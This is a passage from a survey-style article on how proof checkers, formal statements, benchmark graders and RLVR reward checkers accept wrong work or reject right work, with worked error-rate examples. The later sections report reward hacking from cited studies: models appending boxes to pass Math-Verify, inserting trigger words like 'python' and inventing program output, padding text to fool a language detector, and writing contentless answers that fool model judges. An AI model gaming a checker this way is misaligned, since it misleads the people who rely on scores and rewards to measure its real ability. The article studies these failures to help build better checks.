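| FormalMath, smaller subset | 425 | 213 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 244 to 488 each | 37 to 193 each | 0 to 13 each |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

The total was 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Most of the others are warnings. For instance, the program reports a division if it can't prove that the divisor is never zero, because Lean defines 2/0 as 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and found that 42 were real issues. The total can't be used as an error rate, because not every warning is a real issue and some problems are counted several times, since the versions overlap and one statement can trigger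 several warnings.

Half of the 398 proven issues are axioms in ProverBench. If an axiom states the result a model is supposed to prove, the model can cite the axiom instead of proving the result.

Defects in formal statements can lower scores as well as raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, after both had solved none of the originals. In the other direction, the provers they tested scored lower on ProofNet# than on the original ProofNet, which had weaker, easier versions of some problems. They don't give the size of that drop, so the evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

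One ProofNet exercise became easier when it was translated into Lean. It asks for a proof that every group of order 312 has a normal Sylow *p*-subgroup for some prime *p* that divides 312. The intended solution has to find a suitable prime, such as 13. The Lean version doesn't require *p* to be prime, so a model can choose *p* = 1, for which the subgroup contains only the identity and is always normal.

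Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that omissions of this kind leave a statement weaker than intended. This is true when the omission weakens the conclusion, as it does here. But omitting an ordinary hypothesis makes a theorem stronger, which can make it harder to prove or false.

Their leading example is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that a vector space *V* is finite-dimensional. The theorem also holds in infinite dimensions, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement. The Lean version is therefore true and more general than the textbook's, and they are wrong to say that the theorem needs the condition. Deciding whether a difference matters takes mathematical judgment, and auditors can get it wrong too.

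Language models do not yet replace that judgment. On 92 problems with known labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its flags were correct.

### Testing for vacuity

A program can detect some vacuous theorems without judging their meaning. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, take a finished Lean proof, replace the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement, and run the proof again. If the proof still passes, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. This test would flag the proof that *x* = 7, since it works for any other conclusion too.

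They developed the test after finding a fault in their own Lean translation of a reference library of mathematical functions. One entry describes the points in a quarter of the complex plane where the Fresnel integral is zero. The library lists these points by distance from the origin, but the Lean version listed them by their real part, or horizontal position. Some of the points have positive real parts arbitrarily close to zero, so none can come first, which made the hypotheses contradictory. The proof still compiled, every model-based judge in the comparison accepted the translation, and only the vacuity test caught the error.

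The test needs a finished proof, so it can't screen a benchmark of unsolved problems. It can also miss a contradiction when a proof rearranges the conclusion before using the contradictory hypotheses, because replacing the conclusion may break the proof and make the theorem look sound. A simpler test flags theorems that a basic tactic can prove, but it also flags sound theorems that are easy to prove. Across three outside datasets, 21 of the 39 vacuity flags were false alarms.

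Mei and Douglas combine the vacuity test with model judges and a numerical test that, like Danilov and Turuntaev's, compares both sides of a formula at sample points. On 471 statements from their own project, this combination accepted 5 of the 289 incorrect ones (1.7%), while GPT-5.5 alone accepted 28 (9.7%). However, the combination flagged 45.1% of the correct statements, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.5. The incorrect statements included errors modelled on the project's past mistakes, so the combination may do less well elsewhere, although it still accepted fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on two outside datasets.

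The numerical test also found false claims in the original informal problems. One such claim is that, for a certain class of functions, an error is at most *C*|*z*|² for some constant *C* and every *z* with |*z*| ≤ 1. For *eᶻ*, the error is |*z*|, so *C* would have to be at least 1/|*z*|, which grows without limit as *z* approaches zero. The Lean translation was faithful and the model judges accepted it, but the claim is false and so cannot be proved.

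### Searching a large formalisation for faults

These problems grow when a theorem depends on many new definitions. Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026), in *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56*, prove part of a conjecture that classifies certain highly symmetric curved spaces. To check the main result, they wrote roughly 240,000 lines of Lean. The code uses about 500 new definitions and takes up to 17 results from the literature as hypotheses.

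The kernel would accept the proof even if the final theorem applied to nothing. This could happen because the definitions might describe spaces that don't exist, or because one of the assumed results might be false.

When the code still assumed 48 results, Daura Serrano and colleagues had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours searching it for faults. They asked the agent either to find a counterexample to one of the assumed results or to prove the conjecture in the next dimension up, which they did not think was possible with the available methods. An easy proof in the higher dimension would have suggested a contradiction in the assumptions.

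The agent did not find such a proof, but it discovered that two of the 48 assumed results were wrong. One was a faithful translation of a false statement in the literature, and the other was a mistranslation. Daura Serrano and colleagues corrected both, then proved many of the remaining assumptions in Lean.

The search found real faults, so the agent's failure to find more is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't prove that none remain. Constructing one of the known spaces that the theorem describes in Lean would be a stronger test, because it would prove that the definitions apply to at least one space. Daura Serrano and colleagues have not done this yet and consider it one of their most important next steps.

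### Specifications for computer programs

Lean can also prove that a program meets a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program should do. CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks, asks a model to write a specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to a reference specification. The model must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference specification.

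In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of CLEVER's 161 tasks. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In 15 tasks, the reference used "and" where it needed "if … then". For example, a program might be meant to return the largest number in a list, provided the list isn't empty. If the specification instead requires that the list isn't empty and that the result is its largest number, no program can meet it when the list is empty.

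These faults affected both rejections and acceptances. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that Sosso and colleagues count as valid for 159 tasks, but it proved equivalence to the reference for only 67. The agents judged validity, with some inspection by the researchers, so 159 is less certain than the number of faulty references. In 13 other tasks, the reference was sound but the English description also allowed a different reading, which CLEVER rejected. The same agent also proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty references. Those proofs are valid, but they don't show that the programs do what the descriptions require.

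CLEVER's equivalence test can also pass vacuously when no program can meet either specification, because it treats two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs meet them. For example, no program can return a number that is both even and odd, and none can return a number greater than itself, so these two requirements would count as equivalent. Sosso and colleagues found two such cases. They suggest requiring at least one program that meets each specification, which would rule out such cases.

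Even a careful translator may choose a different reading from the reference. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had GPT-4.1-mini translate the numerical entry requirements of clinical trials into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, once as a specification and once as a program. The two translations agreed for 59.3% of the 91 trials he could compare. Some of the disagreement probably came from the prompts, since he asked for a literal reading in one and told the model in the other to infer limits that the text only implied. In an earlier version, both translations started from the same list of extracted facts, and 50 of 52 passed at the first attempt. That high pass rate showed only that the translations shared an interpretation, which could still have been wrong.

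### Open problems with an easier formal version

In November 2025, Aristotle proved a Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 that turned out to be easier than the problem in the original paper. Nguyễn (2025) started a discussion of the result among Lean users in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, explained there that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, and its proof did not appear to apply to the harder one.

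In a comment that appears in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, the mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this before Aristotle found the proof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalisation, but Bloom considered the Lean statement a correct version of a question Erdős asked in at least one source. Bloom's account fits the evidence better, because the difference was already in the informal text. He speculated that Erdős may have meant to ask the harder question and written it down wrongly. If so, even a perfect translation into Lean would have produced the easier problem. The proof was therefore a false accept only if the target was the harder question rather than the printed one.

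Other results depend on which version of a problem someone formalised. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an experiment in which an AI agent attempted 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. For Problem 138 it settled only a variant, and for Problem 12 only two of three parts, so both remain open. In Problem 741, the answer to one part depended on the meaning of "density". A variant isn't always easier, though. For Problem 26, the agent disproved a weaker claim than the original, which disproves the original as well.

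Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, also has more than one formal version. A package on Reservoir, the Lean package registry, contains a disproof of the literal bound from 1946, *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*). According to its description, this result is weaker than the one required in another benchmark, which involves a fixed increase in the exponent of *n*. The term *C*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so a fixed increase eventually exceeds it. It is unclear from the description whether an AI system wrote the proof.

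For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom tried to prevent such mismatches by choosing the statement that best represented each problem. Where a problem had several readings, he usually chose the hardest. An automated pipeline translated 18 of the conjectures into Lean, and he reviewed each translation himself.

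## What strict checks gain and what they cost

Even a proof checker that accepts any valid derivation has some strict requirements. Adamczewski and Bloom's checker requires a proof of one exact theorem and allows only three axioms. Other strict checks require a particular layout, answer format or pattern of steps.

### Five kinds of demand

| What the check demands | Example | Correct work it may reject | Bad output it may accept |
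|---|---|---|---|
| Output format | The answer is in a box | A right answer in a plain sentence | A boxed guess |
| Form of the answer | A fraction is in lowest terms | 6/4 for 3/2, if the task never asked for lowest terms | 3/2 from faulty steps |
| Legal moves | A Lean proof adds no axioms | A sound argument that the model can't write in Lean | A proof of a vacuous theorem |
| Step pattern | Each step applies exactly one rule | A proof that skips an obvious line | A full proof with a false remark added |
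| Stability under renaming | A rule still works after the trains get new names | A right answer that has to name an object | A list of full descriptions |

The fraction rule in OpenAI's PRM800K grader restricts the form of an answer, PrOntoQA's strict metric restricts the steps, and Helff and colleagues' renaming test requires stability under renaming.

A checker can be strict in one respect and lax in another, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) uses separate 0-to-3 labels for how sensitive a checker is to layout and how precisely an answer must match the reference. A checker that requires a boxed answer but accepts 10,001 for 10,000 would rate high for layout and low for precision.

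### The argument for strictness

Call an output *genuine* if it solves the task as the benchmark's designers intended. The argument for a strict check has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A genuine solver can meet the stated demand.
2. Lucky answers and shortcuts meet it less often.
3. So passing a strict check is stronger evidence that an output is genuine.

Suppose that half of 1,000 outputs are genuine. A permissive checker passes 98% of the genuine outputs and 20% of the others, or 490 + 100 = 590. A strict checker passes 80% of the genuine outputs and 5% of the others, or 400 + 25 = 425. With the strict checker, the genuine share of passes rises from 83% to 94%. But the score falls from 59% to 42.5%, while the true share of genuine outputs is 50%. The strict checker also makes more mistakes, 125 compared with 110.

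The conclusion can hold even if a strict check rejects a lot of genuine work, as long as it rejects a larger proportion of the rest. The odds that a passing output is genuine are

(genuine outputs / other outputs) × (pass rate of genuine outputs / pass rate of others).

The second factor is 98/20 = 4.9 for the permissive checker and 80/5 = 16 for the strict one. How much this difference matters depends on how common genuine outputs are.

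| Genuine outputs | Permissive score | Genuine share of permissive passes | Strict score | Genuine share of strict passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.8% | 35% | 12.5% | 64% |
| 50% | 59.0% | 83% | 42.5% | 94% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 98% | 72.5% | 99% |

On hard problems, where genuine solutions are rare, the strict checker gives a more accurate score, and its passes are much more likely to be genuine. On easy problems, it raises the share of passes that are genuine by about one percentage point but lowers the score by almost 18 points.

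### Demands that genuine solvers miss

Genuine solvers can fail a strict check when nobody told them what it requires, or when the requirement has little to do with the task. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, reports both problems in its own exact-match scoring. The scorer marked "the entire limb" wrong because the stored answer had an underscore between the words, and it marked a range wrong because the model had used a different kind of dash.

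The benchmark's developers replaced such fields with fixed lists of options. This reduced false rejects by stopping wording from affecting the score, but it raised the probability of a correct guess from zero to between 1.3% and 25%. They also acknowledge that a list may make a question easier.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) shows how exact match treats important and trivial differences alike. In one case, a model added "American" to a musician's occupation, which was not in the source. In another, it gave the right ISBN but left out the prefix "ISBN:". Both answers failed, though only the first contained invented information.

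Format rules can greatly lower scores, even for strong models. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), which uses problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, compares answers with the reference by position, so a missing line can make correct answers after it count as wrong. Light clean-up of the outputs raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0, and it never lowered a score.

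The layout rule also helped to discourage written reasoning, even though the contest was about reasoning. Thirty-three teams tried having their models write out their reasoning, but this lowered scores on average, and none of the top six kept it. The extra text used up time and made the answers harder to extract.

A format rule can also make a model's answers worse, and a strict checker can then exaggerate the effect. *The Format Tax* (2026) tries to measure reasoning quality separately from format compliance. On MATH-500, its symbolic checker repeatedly failed to recognize correct answers in unfamiliar markup, which made the accuracy loss from structured output look larger than it was. Scoring with a language model instead reduced the measured loss. For writing tasks, a judge scored each text with and without its markup to test whether the markup alone lowered the scores.

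*Questionnaire meets LLM* (2025) argues that strict output constraints and exact matching make its scores reliable and reproducible. Strict checking may be reasonable there because the answers are simple. But a checker can reject the same correct answer every time, so reproducibility alone doesn't show that a score measures the right thing.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) makes a better case for strict checking. It counts unreadable answers as wrong because they partly reflect a failure to follow instructions, but it first searches for answers that a model wrote outside the requested format. After it improved this search for Korean, the remaining failures contained irrelevant explanations, repeated options or no answer at all, and few people would call it a mistake to reject those.

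### Demands that bad outputs meet

A strict check adds no evidence that a model solved the problem when lucky or shortcut outputs can meet its demand as easily as genuine ones. For example, a guess can be written in a box as easily as a calculated answer. If a format rule rejects the same proportion of genuine and other outputs, it might lower the pass rate from 98% under permissive checking to 80% for genuine outputs, and from 20% to 16.3% for the others. Genuine outputs would still make up 83% of passes.

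The score in this case is about 48%. This is closer to the true 50% than either of the earlier scores, but only because the false accepts and false rejects nearly cancel out. A benchmark's average can therefore be accurate even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong.

Training makes format requirements even weaker as checks, because a model can learn the format separately from the task. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which models learned to append a box so that Math-Verify would accept their answers. This is useful if the answers were already correct, but the box no longer helps distinguish good work from bad.

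A designer can test whether a stricter demand excludes bad outputs by collecting outputs known to be bad and counting how many meet it. If nearly all of them do, the demand will reject correct work and little else. The test should include deliberate imitations of good work as well as ordinary mistakes, since a model may learn to produce such imitations during training.

### The index J and random errors

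Statisticians combine the two error rates in Youden's index:

J = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate.

J is the pass rate of genuine outputs minus the pass rate of other outputs. A perfect checker has a J of 1, a checker that ignores the output has a J of 0, and one that passes genuine outputs less often than others has a negative J. In the worked example, the permissive checker has a slightly better J than the strict one (0.78 versus 0.75), although a smaller share of its passes are genuine.

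J is also the factor by which a checker shrinks the difference between two models, provided its error rates are the same for both. If 50% of one model's outputs and 60% of another's are genuine, their scores differ by 7.8 points under the permissive checker and 7.5 under the strict one. But if the better model often ignores the required format, so that the strict checker passes only 60% of its genuine outputs, that model scores 38%, below the weaker model's 42.5%.

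The index has a similar role in RLVR. If the checker's errors depend only on whether an output is genuine, the average reward for a bad output equals the false-accept rate, and the average for a genuine one is higher by J. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only this difference affects training. A smaller J weakens the training signal but does not reverse it as long as J is positive.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts from this that accuracy will rise if J is positive, drift without improving if J is zero, and fall if J is negative. As long as J is positive, its size should affect how fast a model learns but not its final accuracy. The study tested the prediction on Python programming tasks. An experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite also fits the prediction. Researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2, and a model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose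 from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed.

There are several exceptions:

- Many training methods penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. *Rate or Fate?* shows that training then settles at a compromise that depends on J, so more steps may not make up the loss.
- A fixed training budget can end before a slowed model catches up.
- False accepts can cost more than false rejects at the same J. Gupta and Joshi report that, with J at 0.3, the models in the Python experiments reached 14.6 when most errors were false accepts and 16.0 when most were false rejects, compared with 20.8 without errors.
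- Some models tolerate errors badly. One Llama model collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, where J is 0.4.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use known error rates to correct the reward. They subtract the false-accept rate from each verdict (1 for accept, 0 for reject) and divide by J. With a false-accept rate of 10% and a false-reject rate of 20%, J is 0.7, so an accepted output gets (1 − 0.1)/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets about −0.14. The average reward is then exactly 1 for genuine outputs and exactly 0 for the others. The correction has to come after GRPO's rescaling, which would otherwise cancel it.

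Their other method needs only the false-reject rate, which is useful because false accepts are usually harder to measure. If the false-reject rate is 20%, the method gives accepted outputs a weight of 0.2 and rejected ones a weight of −0.8. Genuine outputs then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, while bad outputs average −0.7 if 10% of them are accepted. Training therefore makes bad outputs less likely and, on average, neither rewards nor penalizes genuine ones.

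Both methods assume that errors don't depend on how an output looks. Cai and colleagues tested a case where they do, with a false-accept rate of 20% and a false-reject rate of 5% for some formats and 45% for others. J was positive for every format, but uncorrected training lowered a small Qwen model's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. The method that needs only the false-reject rate raised it to 31.9%. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee improvement when errors follow a pattern.

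### False accepts that a model can learn to produce

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such patterns. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90% in 500 steps. They then repeated the training with one fault in the checker at a time.

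| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reverses some verdicts at random | Slower rise, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Much slower rise |
| Accepts answers fairly close to the right one | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
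| Accepts any output containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The models could learn to avoid false rejects. When the checker rejected English, Qwen began answering in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then received rewards for correct answers and improved, although OLMo only appeared to meet the language requirement.

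False accepts, by contrast, rewarded wrong outputs. With the tolerance fault, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost every output then got the same reward, so GRPO had little training signal.

The keywords led to different results because they were associated with different behaviour. The model trained with "Certainly" added the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. The model trained with "python" wrote code-like text and made up the program's output. For the problem above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

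Egashira and colleagues measure this association with a *conditional advantage*. They take the outputs that contain the trigger, calculate each one's advantage under a correct checker, and average the results:

C(*t*) = (1/|*Sₜ*|) Σ *A*\*(*yᵢ*), summed over the outputs *yᵢ* in *Sₜ*.

Here *Sₜ* is the set of outputs that contain trigger *t*, and *A*\* is the advantage under the correct checker. Accuracy tended to collapse if a trigger was common at the start and its conditional advantage was negative, and to stall if the conditional advantage was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually faded before the model learned to exploit them.

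A stricter checker can do more harm than a looser one. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the tolerance fault accepted, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. This lowered the false-accept rate at the start of training but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. Accepting errors in only one direction probably taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

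Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found similar behaviour with real checkers. They first tested three rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest of four training sets.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with Math-Verify alone and with a small language model rechecking the answers it rejected. Average accuracy on six benchmarks reached 55.0% with Math-Verify alone and 57.3% with the second check, which added 25.7% to the training time. They also trained a version of the small model specifically to judge answers. It judged a fixed set of examples more accurately than the original, but using it for the second check gave an average of only 55.6%. After about 450 steps, training rewards rose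 sharply while accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, declined.

Language model judges can be led to accept answers with no real content, and the model in this experiment had learned to produce such answers. But the rewards from another checker, which gave its verdict without writing out reasoning first, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. That result comes from one checker and one training set.

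*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) shows that false accepts don't always damage a model. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass all of them. An extended version has about 105 other tests per task. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, rewarding one with the original tests and the other with the extra tests, and repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

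The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the stricter tests, but models trained with the original tests were only 0.20 points less accurate on 292 tasks outside the training set, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75. In two other small model families, the difference also stayed within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. The stricter tests made the training reward a better measure of ability but improved the models little or not at all.

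The distinction between lucky answers and shortcuts helps explain why the results differ from those of Egashira and colleagues. Adding "python" worked on every question, so a model could learn it once and use it everywhere. Zhang's wrong programs passed the weak tests of particular tasks. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Untrained models already wrote programs with the same faults, and during training false accepts grew only from 14.5% to 15.2% of rewarded programs. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn a method that works across tasks.

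Zhang also checked whether the stricter tests were right. Of 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, 47.6% were confirmed wrong (interval 36% to 61%). Zhang attributes the other failures to causes such as defective extra tests, invalid inputs and time limits. Counting every disagreement as a false accept would have roughly doubled the count of wrong programs.

### Reducing the cost

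The easiest remedy is to state the required form in the prompt. This makes the requirement fair, but it may still be irrelevant to what the benchmark is meant to test. Models also don't always follow the instruction. The Qwen3 models, for example, did not use the requested "Answer:" line. Benchmarks that state the rule therefore also need to count how many answers fail only because they break it.

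Reporting correctness and format separately shows how many answers fail only because of their format. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) originally scored the boxed answer if there was one and otherwise searched the text for an option letter, so models that always used a box were scored more strictly than models that never did. One such search extracted "W", which was not among the options. The leaderboard now gives the strict score with the lenient one beside it, and the developers publish how often the program could read an answer. Readers can then decide whether following the format matters for their purpose.

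A second checker can review the answers that a strict checker rejects, as in TinyV. Suppose it accepts 70% of the genuine outputs and 10% of the bad outputs that the strict checker in the worked example rejected. Together, the two checkers pass 94% of all genuine outputs and 14.5% of all bad ones. J rises from 0.75 to 0.795 and the score moves from 42.5% to about 54%, but the share of passes that are genuine falls from 94% to 87%. The second check helps most when it rarely accepts bad outputs.

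*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested model-based checkers on about 4,000 science and mathematics questions. Checkers trained for the task were the most accurate but rejected some valid variants of the correct answer. General-purpose models accepted more of these variants but also more wrong answers.

Results from training are mixed too. Cai and colleagues report these average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks:

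| Model | Before training | Rules only | Model judge only | Rules, then second check | Second check and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Unlike Huang and colleagues, Cai and colleagues found that rechecking the answers the rules rejected gave worse results than the rules alone for three of the four models. Rechecking helped all four when they used it only to estimate the false-reject rate for their correction. Replacing the rules with a model judge gave even worse results. The error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, as listed by Gupta and Joshi, give a J of about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the judge.

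Designers can also look for faults before anyone uses the checker. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, does this by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many altered inputs to see where it fails. The method has four steps:

1. Start with tasks whose correct answers are known.
2. Generate altered outputs, such as answers without a final marker, contradictory answers and equivalent fractions.
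3. Run the checker and a stricter version of it on each output.
4. Inspect the outputs that only the original checker accepts, fix the fault and test again with new alterations.

In one test, Ray deliberately built a poor checker that took the first number in a response as the answer, and it accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a final-answer marker reduced this to 28, and also tightening the numerical comparison reduced it to zero. Adding the fixes one at a time shows which are worth their drawbacks. Because the faults were deliberate, the initial rate doesn't show how often checkers in real use accept wrong answers.

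Ray also warns that stricter checks aren't always better, but the accompanying experiment doesn't show a downside. Math-Verify accepted 50 of 100 test answers, while a stricter checker based on SymPy accepted 40 and failed to parse more answers than Math-Verify did. Both accepted all 40 answers that Ray had labelled correct. The ten that only Math-Verify accepted contained the right value in ordinary text without a final-answer marker, so they were wrong only under Ray's format rule. A fuzzing test needs many correct answers in unusual forms to show the downside of strictness, as Xin's audit had.

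An audit can also use ordinary model outputs. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The counts predicted where false accepts would occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80. During training, false accepts made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on the tasks the audit had flagged and 2.1% on the others.

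If a designer can't fix a training checker, occasionally using a more reliable one may limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues found that when they used a correct checker at one step in ten, most runs that would have stalled were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing the trigger.

Finally, benchmark developers can publish their checkers' error rates. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol that includes:

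- the checker's version, its extraction settings and how often it fails to return a verdict;
- its false-accept and false-reject rates on the model's own outputs, at both the start and end of training;
- tests with outputs designed to fool it, if the checker is a model;
- a more trusted measure of accuracy beside the training reward;
- results from several training runs and more than one model family;
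- the individual verdicts and the code.

Readers can use published rates to correct a score by subtracting the false-accept rate and dividing by J, the same calculation that Cai and colleagues apply to rewards. In the worked example, (0.59 − 0.20)/0.78 and (0.425 − 0.05)/0.75 both give the true 50%. But the correction is sensitive to mistakes in the rates. If a developer had estimated the permissive checker's false-accept rate at 15% instead of 20%, the corrected score would be 53%. The correction also can't identify which passing outputs are genuine.

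The error rates used to correct a model's score have to be measured on that model's own answers. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify wrongly rejected more correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones, because the problems only strong models could solve often had answers that were harder to compare. Applying the weaker models' false-reject rate to a stronger model would therefore leave its corrected score too low.
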